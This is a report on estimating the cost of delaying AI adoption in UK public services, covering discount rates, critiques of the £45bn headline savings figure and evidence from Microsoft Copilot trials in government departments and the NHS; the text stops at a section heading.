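# Estimating the cost of delay when AI deployment in public services is slowed

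## What a cost of delay is and how it is calculated

The cost of delay is the discounted difference in net benefit between deploying a system on an earlier date and deploying it on a later one, such as this year rather than next. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence in hospitals, schools, tax offices and police call centres, often more slowly than the technology would allow. While they run tests, consult staff, negotiate contracts and wait for rules, the people who would have gained from a system go without it.

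The figures quoted in public debate are usually headline estimates rather than costs of delay. A headline estimate is the yearly benefit at full adoption, mostly before anyone has deducted costs and failures. The best-known British example is the £45bn a year that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) gave for "full potential digitisation" of public services. A headline estimate is one input to a cost of delay, which takes several more steps to calculate.

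### The terms of the calculation

Estimating the cost of delay starts with the benefit at full use, which is what a system would yield in a year if it handled all the work it was meant for. Analysts measure this benefit against a counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise, including improvements that would have come without AI. The counterfactual is easy to get wrong. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports an estimate by Defra, the UK's environment department, that 60% of the calls to Defra's contact centres result from broken or unclear digital pathways. A chatbot that answered those calls would look very productive compared with the present service, but much less so compared with a service that had a working web form. If Defra were going to fix the form next year anyway, most of the chatbot's benefit would end then.

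The adoption rate is the share of eligible work in which staff or the public actually use the system at a given time. It rises slowly and may never reach 100%. A senior leader at the British driver licensing agency told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that over 80% of the agency's services were online, yet it still processed 45,000 items of mail a day. The government adopted a "cloud-first" policy in 2013 and funded departments to carry it out. More than a decade later, about 55% of central government organisations had moved over 60% of their systems to the cloud. This record is evidence of how quickly government might adopt AI assistants, but it is probably pessimistic because switching on an assistant is easier than moving an organisation's computer systems.

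The realisation rate is the share of measured time savings that becomes lower spending, more output or better service. A cashable saving is one that lowers spending, as opposed to freeing staff time for other work. For example, the UK tax authority has introduced an AI-assisted tool that simplifies more than 900 pages of tax guidance, and it expects related calls to fall by 30%. If it then pays for fewer call handlers, the saving is cashable. If the same handlers answer other calls sooner, taxpayers get a better service but the budget does not change. Both outcomes have value, but an analyst who counts the same freed hour as both money and extra output is double-counting. In the York Health Economics Consortium's newsletter, *All the latest news from YHEC* (2026), Rachael MacDonald warns against simply multiplying hours saved by staff costs. The value depends on how the time is freed, what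 staff can realistically do with it and who benefits.

The implementation failure rate is the share of deployments that do not deliver the planned benefit within the planned time. An estimate for a large public system should not assume that this rate is zero. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that only 9% of the government's major technology programmes were rated "Green", meaning that successful delivery is highly likely. These ratings are forecasts, so they do not give the failure rate itself. The remaining inputs are the running costs and the expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of damage multiplied by its size.

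Put together, the terms give:

**Net benefit in year t = benefit at full use × adoption rate × realisation rate × (1 − implementation failure rate) − running costs − expected harm**

Suppose a system would be worth £100m a year at full use. With adoption at 60%, realisation at 50% and a failure rate of 20%, the gross benefit is £24m. After £10m of running costs and £2m of expected harm, £12m remains. The first four terms multiply, so moderate shortfalls in each combine into a large one. Running costs do not shrink with them. If adoption halves to 30%, the gross benefit falls to £12m, but the licences, support staff and training may still cost £10m.

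The formula simplifies by treating a failed deployment as worth nothing, though some failed deployments deliver benefits late or in part. It also has no separate term for set-up spending, which should be counted in the year the government pays it. The rates in the formula must not overlap. For example, if a trial gave a tool to a thousand officials and averaged the time saved over all of them, including those who never opened it, that average already reflects the adoption rate, and multiplying by the rate again would understate the benefit.

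The cost of delay is then the sum of these yearly net benefits on the early path, minus the same sum on the late path, with each year discounted at a rate r:

**Cost of delay = Σ [early net benefit in year t ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ] − Σ [late net benefit in year t ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ]**

The result can be negative. If the early system would cost more than it yields, a delay saves money.

### Discounting

Discounting converts benefits in different years into today's values. In Britain the rules come from the Green Book, the finance ministry's manual for judging public spending. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement published that February, set the rate at 3.5% a year by adding two parts. The first was 1.5%, because people prefer to have things sooner and a catastrophe may intervene. The second was 2%, because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will mean less to them.

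The government cut that rate to 3% in the autumn 2026 Budget, as the University of York (2026) announced, after a review that one of its professors co-led. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, had argued that the old figure for growth in consumption, 2% a year, described the second half of the twentieth century and that 1.5% was now more realistic. They arrived at a rate of 2% for risk-free benefits, close to the real return on government bonds, and added one percentage point because the payoffs of public projects tend to rise and fall with the economy. At 3%, a pound of benefit counts for 97p if it arrives in a year and 74p if it arrives in ten.

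Under the Treasury's rules, the discount rate applies only to real values, so an analyst must remove inflation first. The rate also does not apply to past years, so the loss from a delay that has already happened does not grow with interest.

Health has had its own discount rate, which HM Treasury set at 1.5% in February 2026. The Treasury left out the part of the general rate that accounts for rising wealth, reasoning that an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person. Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the separate rate. They would convert each year's health gains into money, let the money value of health rise by about 2% a year, and discount the result at the general rate. This is nearly the same as discounting health at 1.5% if the general rate is 3.5%, or at about 1% if the general rate is 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five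 in part, so anyone appraising a health system now should check the February 2026 figure of 1.5% against the revised guidance.

NICE, which appraises treatments for the health service, has a different practice. Maloney and Afentou, in *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, reviewed its appraisals up to March 2026 and describe a standard rate of 3.5% for both costs and health effects, with 1.5% allowed only in exceptional circumstances. Two British public bodies could therefore apply quite different rates to the health benefits of the same diagnostic tool. For a delay of a year or two, though, the rate is far from the most important choice.

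### A lost year and a postponed one

A hypothetical system yields £100m at the end of each year for ten years. Leaving costs aside for now, those benefits are worth £853m today at a 3% discount rate. The loss from a one-year delay depends on whether the end date moves too.

If the end date does not change, the late path has nine years of benefit, compared with ten on the early path. It loses the first year, which was worth £97m.

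If the system runs for ten years whenever it starts, a delayed start loses the benefit of year one but gains that of year eleven, which is worth £72m today, so the delay costs £25m. Estimates for the same system and delay can therefore differ by a factor of almost four, depending on whether the year of benefit is treated as lost or postponed. At the old rate of 3.5%, which studies from before the change will have used, the lost year still comes to about £97m and the postponement to about £28m.

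Postponing a stream of benefits by one year costs a fraction r ÷ (1 + r) of its present value, however the benefits are spread over time. At a discount rate of 3%, that is 2.9%. The extra year of benefits at the end partly makes up for the year lost at the start, but the longer the system lasts, the later that extra year comes and the less it is worth today. Postponing a thirty-year system with the same yearly benefits costs £57m. For a system that never ends, the cost is £97m, the full present value of the first year's benefits.

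A lower discount rate reduces the cost of postponement, because the year of benefits gained at the end counts for more. Health benefits are discounted at a low rate to give future health more weight, which has the odd effect of making delay look less costly. At a rate of 1.5%, the cost of postponing health benefits of £100m a year over ten years falls to £14m.

Which of the two calculations applies depends on what ends the system's life. A scanner wears out some years after a hospital installs it, so installing it later postpones both its benefits and the end of its life. Delaying a project to digitise paper records also postpones the benefits, which begin when the project finishes. A tool that supports a benefit scheme due to close in 2031 has a fixed end, so starting a year late permanently loses a year of use. The same is true of a tool for managing an epidemic. Much AI software also has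 an end date that does not depend on when a department signs the contract, because a product built on today's models becomes obsolete when better ones arrive.

### Losses that no later year makes good

The postponement calculation treats a benefit in year eleven as a substitute for one in year one. This is reasonable for money, because a government can borrow in one year and repay in another. For health, the substitution works when adding up totals but not for individual patients. A patient who dies in the first year because nobody spotted a tumour on a scan gains nothing from the scans that the system reads in year eleven, which benefit someone else.

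Hayden Holmes observes in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, that people cannot trade or save health as they can money. Health at any moment also has a maximum. Health economists score it from zero to one, and a year at one is a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. If someone spends this year at 0.7 because they did not get treatment that would have brought them to 0.9, they cannot make up the difference by spending a later year at 1.1.

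Lost school years are similar, though the loss is less final. If a tutoring system that would have helped a seven-year-old learn to read faster arrives a year late, the pupil will already be eight. The pupil may catch up partly or fully, and estimating how much requires evidence. But the extra cohort that the system serves at the end of its life will be other children.

An analyst can handle this by reporting both the population total, in which later beneficiaries offset earlier ones, and the losses to people who were patients or pupils during the delay. British rules allow this. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) includes distributional effects in its definition of social value, and under the changes described in HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), decision makers are not allowed to judge value for money by a single summary figure.

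### Why the headline figure times the years of delay is wrong

The common shortcut is to multiply a headline estimate by the length of the delay, so a system worth £100m a year that arrives one year late is counted as a £100m loss. This is about right only if the system reaches full use at once, costs nothing to run, ends on a fixed date and would be no better if deployed a year later. Changing these assumptions one at a time, for the same invented system at 3%, gives the following results.

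| Assumptions | Cost of a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Full use from the start, fixed end date | £97m |
| Full use from the start, all ten years postponed | £25m |
| Use builds up over five years, fixed end date, late roll-out equally slow | £92m |
| Use builds up over five years, fixed end date, late roll-out catches up at once | £19m |
| Full use, fixed end date, running costs of £40m a year | £58m |
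| Full use, fixed end date, late system yields 15% more each year | −£16m |

Even when adoption is gradual, a one-year delay can cost a full year's benefit, unless the late starter can catch up. In the table, use rises by a fifth of the eligible work each year until it is complete, and the first year yields £20m. A roll-out that starts a year late and grows at the same rate is £20m behind in each of the first five years, so the delay costs £100m, a full year's benefit at complete adoption. This equals the benefit of the last year of the roll-out, when use is at its highest, which the delay pushes past the fixed end date. If adoption had reached only 50% by the end of the ten years, the delay would have cost at most £50m.

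Whether a department that starts late catches up depends on what is holding adoption back. In the survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's review, 70% of respondents thought their data was poorly co-ordinated and hard to share between systems. A department that uses a year's delay to improve its data may well roll the system out faster afterwards, but one that doesn't will meet the same obstacles a year later.

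Delay also postpones costs, and more of them than it used to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes a shift over the past 15 to 20 years from buying hardware and software outright to paying for subscriptions and continuous improvement. A department that has not started does not pay the subscription, and it can use the money and staff for something else. The value of the best alternative use is the opportunity cost of starting early. However, if the end date is fixed, a department that starts a year late still pays nearly all the set-up costs and has one year less to recover them.

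In the last row of the table, the cost of delay is negative. The row assumes that waiting a year means starting with a system that yields 15% more, and nine years of that system are worth more than ten years of the ordinary one. The break-even improvement is about 13%. This holds only if the early starter cannot upgrade. If it can switch cheaply to the better system as soon as that appears, the lost year costs £97m again, so delay costs more when the contract for the early system allows cheap replacement. Britain's record on replacing old systems gives little reason to expect quick upgrades, since outdated technology made up an estimated 28% of central government systems in 2024, up from 26% the year before. Waiting may also help even if the product does not improve, because a year of other people's trials can show whether the system works at all (the value of information). That would enter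 the formula as a lower failure rate and less expected harm.

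## How the large estimates of yearly savings are built

The estimated saving of £45bn a year for British public services is one of several headline estimates of similar size. Two studies from 2024 gave £40bn and £38bn. Any error in such an estimate also affects a cost of delay calculated from it.

### The parts of the £45bn

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has since abolished, published the figure in January 2025 as "over £45 billion", or 4–7% of public spending. It gave no breakdown. In April Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, explained the figure in a letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the MPs who scrutinised the department. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, Clark attributed £36bn to simplifying and automating work, £4bn to moving services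 to cheaper online channels and £6bn to reducing fraud and error. Clark also gave an upper bound of £72bn for the first part. Adding the other two parts unchanged gives these totals:

| Source of the benefit | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying and automating work | £36bn | £72bn |
| Moving services online | £4bn | £4bn |
| Less fraud and error | £6bn | £6bn |
| Total | £46bn | £82bn |

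If £46bn is 4% of public spending, 7% is about £80bn. The department's percentage range therefore seems to match the range between the lower and upper totals, with £45bn as the minimum. Ministers have not always described £45bn as a minimum. In an answer to Parliament that June, published in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025), Clark spoke of "up to £45 billion".

In *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, Dunton (2025) reported that Baroness Jones, another minister at the department, had put the savings from fraud at £10bn in a written answer of 1 April. But the text of that answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) gives £6bn, the same as Clark's letter. With £10bn, the parts would add up to £50bn. The most likely explanation is a slip in the article, because its subheading gives £10bn as the total for online services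 and fraud together.

Clark called the £36bn conservative, but the analysis behind it estimated the maximum possible gain in productivity. At an October 2025 hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, its chair, Chi Onwurah, said the department had told the MPs that its method assumed all routine tasks would be automated. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, replied that he did not know what a routine task was and was not sure the government did either (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The £36bn is therefore a cautious estimate of what complete automation would yield, not a forecast of what departments will automate.

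Clark's letter also included an estimate that AI could cut "baseline" spending by 31%. If the £36bn is 31% of that baseline, the baseline is about £116bn, or a tenth of public spending.

Part of the £36bn is extrapolated. The Central Digital and Data Office, a government unit, had studied central government, the NHS and the police, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology applied the findings to the entire public sector. To do this, analysts multiply the gain per pound or per employee in the part studied by the size of the rest. This works if the rest does similar work in similar conditions, but much of it is schools and councils. Teachers spend a large part of the day in front of a class, and automating paperwork does not shorten that time. Councils do process applications and payments as central departments do, but the department found that only 2% of local government staff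 worked in digital and data roles, compared with about 6% in central government. More than 320 councils also negotiated their own technology contracts, so a tool that works in one does not automatically reach the others.

Baroness Jones described an even bigger extrapolation, from an analysis of the civil service to the wider public sector. The civil service employs about half a million of Britain's six million public sector workers.

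The £45bn also includes savings from digitisation in general. Web forms can work without AI, so a government that slowed its use of AI could still save most of the £4bn from moving services online, and probably some of the rest of the £45bn.

### No date, no cost and no place in the forecasts

Clark wrote that the government expected the savings over the long term but gave no date. Without a date, nobody can compare an early path with a late one to work out the cost of delay. The date also affects what the savings are worth today. If the public sector first saves the full £45bn twenty years from now, that year's saving is worth about £25bn today at a discount rate of 3%.

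The department also did not know how much it would cost to achieve the savings. Baroness Jones wrote that they would take "substantial, bespoke investment", which officials were still trying to estimate for the largest opportunities. For comparison, the whole public sector spent about £26bn on digital technology in 2023.

When asked how much of the £45bn would be cashable, Baroness Jones said a "sizable proportion" would be and promised a more detailed method online. In May, the department answered a further question by referring to the original review. It confirmed that the total included both cashable savings and other benefits, but declined to separate them. According to the answer in Parallel Parliament, the estimate was meant to show the "value at stake", and any actual project would need its own appraisal under the Green Book.

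The Treasury did not build the £45bn into its plans. In April 2025, a peer asked whether that spring's budget statement or the official forecast included it. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore replied that the figure was a long-term potential benefit, and that judging its fiscal effects was a matter for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the forecast (Parallel Parliament). An MP later asked why the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, had left the figure out. Darren Jones, then the minister in charge of public spending, also called it a long-term estimate and pointed to a nearer target of at least 5% savings and efficiencies in every department by 2028–29 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

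Davies told the committee that the efficiency plans departments published with that review added up to about £8bn or £9bn, which he thought much more reasonable. That is about a fifth of the £45bn. These plans have a deadline, and departments have to report on them every year, so they are a better starting point for estimating what a delay would cost in this decade. About three-quarters mention AI, but they cover more than technology. The health department's plan, for example, also includes savings from keeping staff longer and reducing sickness absence. Davies found the plans vague about how much each initiative would save.

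### What witnesses and MPs made of the £45bn

Laura Gilbert, who had set up the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, had seen how analysts produced estimates like these. In March 2025 she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the method was "perfectly good" and the result "a guess" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). She was not hostile to the idea, as she was then running a programme on AI in government for the Ellison Institute of Technology and the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank behind the £40bn estimate.

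Gilbert divided the £45bn into two parts. Some gains come early and easily, from automating large tasks that do not depend on old systems. Much of the rest would come from many small projects, each of which might take a year and a half of investment to save 1% and occupy people who could be doing something more useful. If she is right, most of the cost of a delay comes from holding up the easy projects, and delaying the small ones loses little and may save money. Gilbert wanted the government to replace the single figure with a list of 15 to 25 planned achievements, each with its own evaluation.

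Davies mainly doubted that the £45bn could be saved in cash. Most government spending goes on salaries and infrastructure, so saving that much in cash would require large cuts in staff or investment. He thought it more achievable to provide £45bn worth of better services from existing budgets.

Two of the witnesses also questioned how much of the gain needs AI. Richard Pope, who had worked on the government website GOV.UK, described new planning software that had saved council officers a lot of time and, as far as he knew, contained no AI. Davies said public servants often told him that the biggest gains would come from working wi-fi, or a laptop that did not take 30 minutes to start. If departments would make such repairs anyway, the time saved belongs in the counterfactual. Pope also warned that projects meant to save money tend to produce services that work badly for the public, although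 it is hard to digitise a paper service without saving something.

In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* listed "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government, along with outdated systems, dependence on a few large suppliers and dependence on foreign technology. The committee gave the "supposed" £45bn as its example of hype. It argued that such projections weakened the credibility of the government's case, confused and demoralised civil servants, and taught people that optimism would be rewarded more than results.

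The committee had also asked for annual figures on what departments spend on digital programmes. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government replied that its financial systems could not produce them and that it would consider how to improve this over time. Without these figures, the government cannot calculate a net benefit, even if the £45bn turns out to be right. The government also promised a strategy to address dependence on single suppliers, and a plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on outdated systems.

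### Multiplying tasks by pay

Most large estimates of yearly savings rely on the task-exposure method, which values AI by the working time it could free. Analysts list the tasks that make up each occupation and the share of working time each takes. Human judges, or a language model that reads the task descriptions, then rate which tasks AI could speed up and by how much. Finally, analysts multiply the freed time by pay and by the number of workers.

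Here is the calculation for an invented benefits caseworker:

| Task | Share of working time | Time AI saves on the task | Working time freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right guidance | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Writing letters | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Checking claims | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Interviewing claimants | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 24% |

If a caseworker costs £40,000 a year, the freed time is worth £9,600. For 100,000 caseworkers, that comes to £960m a year.

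An analyst can produce the £960m estimate before anyone has used the tool, by assuming that every caseworker will use it for every suitable task and that each freed hour is worth what the employer pays for it. With adoption at 60% and a realisation rate of 50%, the estimate falls to £288m. Government trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant have since tested both assumptions.

The ratings in the third column are the weakest part, because they are judgements about tasks in the abstract. A judge who reads "checking claims" does not see the missing documents or the three computer systems a caseworker has to log into. But the method can also produce figures that are too low. It values only the time spent on existing tasks, so it leaves out better decisions and new services. The ratings also go out of date, and models have improved greatly since 2024, when analysts made most of the British estimates.

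### The £40bn and £38bn studies

*Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI could bring the British public sector productivity gains worth £40bn a year, after set-up and running costs. The Tony Blair Institute published the paper with Faculty, a British AI company whose chief executive co-signed the foreword. The paper cites a government view that AI could improve up to a third of public-sector tasks.

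A calculation with round numbers turns a share like that into tens of billions of pounds. Suppose the public sector pays its staff £250bn a year, roughly the British figure, and AI halves the time needed for a third of the work. The freed time is then worth £42bn a year. But Macon-Cooney and colleagues also quote a finding that knowledge workers who used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, finished tasks 25% faster. If AI saves a quarter of the time instead of half, the result drops to £21bn. The institute's own model is more detailed, but any such estimate depends just as directly on the assumed speed-up.

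The paper also gives a total of £200bn over five years, which is five times £40bn. If use rose by a fifth of its full level each year, a gain of £40bn a year at full use would add up to only £120bn over the first five years. The £200bn therefore requires either full use from the first year or later gains well above £40bn a year. The savings from individual projects also fall far short of the total. For example, the paper forecasts that AI will cut the cost of government consultations by 80%, but this would save £65m a year, less than 0.2% of the £40bn. Most of the total has to come from small amounts of time saved by millions of staff.

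Google Cloud commissioned the £38bn estimate from Public First, a consultancy. *Generative AI could save UK's public sector up to £38 billion* (Chatterjee, 2024) describes it as the most that generative AI could save each year by 2030. Public First combined its own modelling with a poll of 415 public administration workers. The poll is useful evidence on the adoption rate. Only 12% of managers said they had already deployed AI tools significantly, 34% were confident that their staff had the right skills, and 60% saw legal or regulatory barriers that would make them cautious.

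Public First converted the saving into familiar units, including the equivalent of over 160,000 police officers. That is nearly as many officers as the whole UK has, so it cannot mean time saved by the police themselves. The consultancy also warned that the Treasury would have to find another £12bn in the next fiscal year if Britain could not use generative AI to raise public-sector productivity. The £12bn is better read as the cost of stagnant productivity from any cause than as a cost of delaying AI. The study appeared in November 2024 and the next fiscal year began in April, and no department could have adopted AI widely enough in five months to avoid such a bill.

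Gilbert told the committee that several organisations had independently come up with roughly £45bn. Their agreement offers little reassurance, because studies that apply similar ratings to the same public-sector pay bill will tend to agree whether or not the ratings are right. Public First's other 2024 study, a report for Microsoft, estimated that AI could save the public sector about £17bn by 2035, according to *Delaying AI’s Rollout in the U.K. by Five Years* (Jackson, 2024). The £17bn is almost certainly a yearly figure, because Public First compared it with the pay of 330,000 nurses, or about £51,500 each. Within six months, the consultancy published estimates of £17bn for 2035 and £38bn for 2030. The lower figure has a different scope, covering mainly routine tasks and administration, but a reader who saw only one of the studies would form a very different idea of what a delay costs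 than a reader who saw only the other.

All of these organisations had some interest in a large estimate. Google, Microsoft and Faculty sell AI. The government was making the case for its digital programme, and The Stack's *HMG sees “£45 billion jackpot” if it gets IT right* reported that the management consultancy Bain & Co. had delivered the review containing the £45bn estimate. These interests are a good reason to check the assumptions that raise the total, especially full adoption, though they do not make the arithmetic wrong.

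### What a five-year delay would cost

*Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, Public First's report for Microsoft, also explicitly estimates the cost of delay. If AI took five more years to roll out fully, the report estimates that its economic impact in 2035 would be over £150bn smaller. Public First put the full impact at more than £550bn of extra GDP by 2035, so the delay would remove about 27% of it.

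The £150bn is the loss in a single year, 2035, and covers the whole economy, including shops, banks and factories. Microsoft's publicity made both points unclear. Its *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* states that the delay "could cost the UK £150 billion by 2035", which reads like a total for all the years up to 2035. A Microsoft brochure for public-sector customers also used "by 2035" and put the £150bn beside the £17bn saving for public services, so a hurried reader could easily think both figures were for government.

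A simple model gives a similar result. It compares two cases in which AI spreads through the economy at a steady pace from 2024, reaching full use after eleven years in one and sixteen in the other. By 2035 the faster economy has reached full use, while the slower one is eleven-sixteenths of the way there, or 69%. The missing 31% of £550bn is £172bn. The gap grows each year until 2035, then shrinks until the slower economy catches up in 2040.

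The two misreadings of the £150bn err in opposite directions. If the gap grows steadily to £150bn in 2035, the losses over the eleven years total about £900bn before discounting, so taking £150bn for the cumulative loss understates Public First's claim by a factor of six. Taking it for the loss to public services overstates the claim by far more. Applying the same 27% to the £17bn gives a loss to public services of about £4.6bn in 2035, and about £28bn over the eleven years. Using the Tony Blair Institute's £40bn instead, the loss in 2035 would be about £11bn. These conversions are rough, because public services may not adopt AI at the same pace as the rest of the economy, and they depend on every assumption in the original estimates.

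Public First also did not set out to estimate the cost of safety checks. The obstacles Jackson lists from the report include a shortage of computing capacity, slow planning decisions, small firms that do not use cloud services and a lack of digital skills. Microsoft, which was investing £2.5bn in the UK over three years, stressed planning, power and permits. Removing every safety test from public-sector AI would leave most of these obstacles in place.

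BCG, another consultancy, has built a more recent model of AI in the British economy from 2026 to 2036 that explicitly includes adoption. Its *AI Productivity Model Methodology* calculates the effect on each sector by multiplying the gain in worker productivity, the share of tasks exposed to AI, and the change in the share of firms using it. For example, a 30% gain, 40% exposure and a 25-percentage-point rise in adoption would raise the sector's productivity by 3%. If a delay halved the rise in adoption, productivity would rise by only 1.5%.

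BCG estimates that broad use of off-the-shelf tools would add about £400bn to GDP over a decade, and that building tools into companies' work could raise this to around £1 trillion. These appear to be ten-year totals. The lower estimate corresponds to 0.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which in an economy of about £3 trillion would add some £90bn in the tenth year and £500bn over all ten years. The higher estimate corresponds to 0.8 points, while Public First assumed 2 points for its £550bn estimate. If BCG's growth figures are closer to the truth, the same five-year slowdown would cost the whole economy roughly £20bn to £60bn in the final year instead of £150bn.

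## Time saved in government offices and what became of it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant based on large language models, built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Microsoft programs that many British officials already use. Staff ask it to draft letters, summarise meetings and find documents. Several public bodies have tested it since 2024. Their trials provide evidence on how much staff use such a tool and how much time it frees, which are both inputs to an estimate of the cost of delay. The reported savings range from about 12 to 43 minutes a day. None of the trials has shown that the time saved led to lower spending or more output.

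### What 20,000 staff reported

The cross-government trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), twelve organisations, including the Home Office and the tax authority, gave licences to 20,000 staff. About 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in 30 days. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated in a survey how much time it saved them on an average day, choosing from options that ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

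The lowest answer the survey offered was "none or less than 5 minutes", even for people Copilot had slowed down, which pushes the average up, while the 60-minute cap pushes it down. The response rate is a bigger source of uncertainty, because only 36% of licence holders answered and nearly all of them used the tool. The average over all 20,000 licences would be about 21 minutes if active users who did not answer saved as much time as those who did, and 9 minutes if only the people who answered saved any time.

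The trial had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service could not tell how staff had spent the time saved. The service also did not name the model behind Copilot. In late 2024 that model came from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation and was far weaker than the models of 2026. Users complained that Copilot struggled with nuance and complex data, and newer models may well do better at both.

### Diaries and a comparison group

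The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, collected more detail, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 it asked them to keep a diary for a week, listing each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department analysed 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

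The analysts then made a correction that was missing from the cross-government survey. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The average saving on a data analysis task fell from 2 hours to 36 minutes. Image generation went from a saving of an hour and a half to a loss of half an hour. After the correction, drafting documents saved the most time per task, at 1.3 hours, down from 1.5.

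Multiplying the average time saved on each task by the number of times staff recorded it gives a saving of roughly 55 minutes a day for each person who kept a diary. Correcting for unused output and extra tasks reduces this to about 25 minutes. The correction may go too far, because extra tasks can be worth doing. For example, if Copilot writes up a meeting that nobody used to minute, the notes may be useful.

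Both totals still depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken. As a check, the department watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do short tasks. An analyst who did not know which people had used Copilot scored the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
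| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of this. Still, counting minutes can overstate the benefit. Copilot users finished the slides almost eight minutes sooner, but their work was so inaccurate that somebody would have had to redo it.

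The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. But productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it, so this is only weak evidence against an effect.

*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports a much larger comparison by the Department for Work and Pensions. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the department gave Copilot to 3,549 central office staff, who had volunteered or been put forward by colleagues. It then surveyed these users and a random sample of staff without licences, drawn to match the users in grade and business area. Replies came from 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences. The main measure was the time staff spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.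 Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the time saved without asking users to imagine their work without Copilot.

The raw difference was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and other personal characteristics raised it only to 11 or 12, but also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19, the published result. The department says that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, so comparing them with less keen colleagues hides part of the saving. That is possible, but the department asked users about their interest in AI only after they had worked with Copilot for months, which may have changed how they remembered their earlier attitude. Because the estimate depends so much on this one adjustment, it is less certain than its narrow margin of error, 17 to 22 minutes, suggests.

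The 19 minutes is also unlikely to be a daily total. The department gives a separate estimate for each of the eight tasks, from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. These estimates average 19 minutes and add up to 155, more than a third of a working day. The published figure therefore looks like an average saving per task. A total of 155 minutes is hard to believe, since only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. Averaging the users' direct answers by the Government Digital Service's method gives about 37 minutes a day. Staff probably misjudged how long they spent on individual tasks, and a comparison group cannot fix that problem.

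Both departments also took part in the cross-government trial, so their results do not independently confirm the 26 minutes.

### The NHS figures of 43 and 12 minutes

In October 2025 the health department announced that a Copilot trial with more than 30,000 staff in 90 NHS organisations had found a saving of 43 minutes a day per person. The following year, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* repeated the figure in announcing Copilot for 505,000 staff. The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* valued the roll-out at roughly £120m.

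The 2025 announcement also included a monthly total that does not fit the reported saving of 43 minutes a day per employee. Healthcare Management, in *NHS AI trial delivers 'unprecedented' time and cost savings*, reported that a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month, and that the estimate of money saved assumed 100,000 users. If the hours assume the same number, each user saves four hours a month, or about 12 minutes per working day. At 43 minutes a day, 100,000 users would save more than 1.4 million hours a month. The note-taking part of the total supports the assumption of 100,000 users. Pharmacy.biz, in *AI-powered support can help NHS save 43 minutes per employee*, gives it as 83,333 hours a month, which is 50 minutes for each of 100,000 users.

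Office Watch, relaying an account in the magazine Private Eye, reports in *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day* that a freedom of information request revealed the source of the 43-minute figure. It came from 86 case studies nominated by the participating organisations, although the same document elsewhere gives the number as 69. Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot installations, wrote the report. The report also contained savings of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month, which Office Watch converted to 12 minutes a day.

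The details about the case studies are second-hand, but the 12-minute figure does not depend on them because the announced total implies it too. Neither the 12-minute figure nor the 43-minute one comes from measuring 30,000 people at work, so the first cannot be treated as a correction of the second.

### Trials with random allocation

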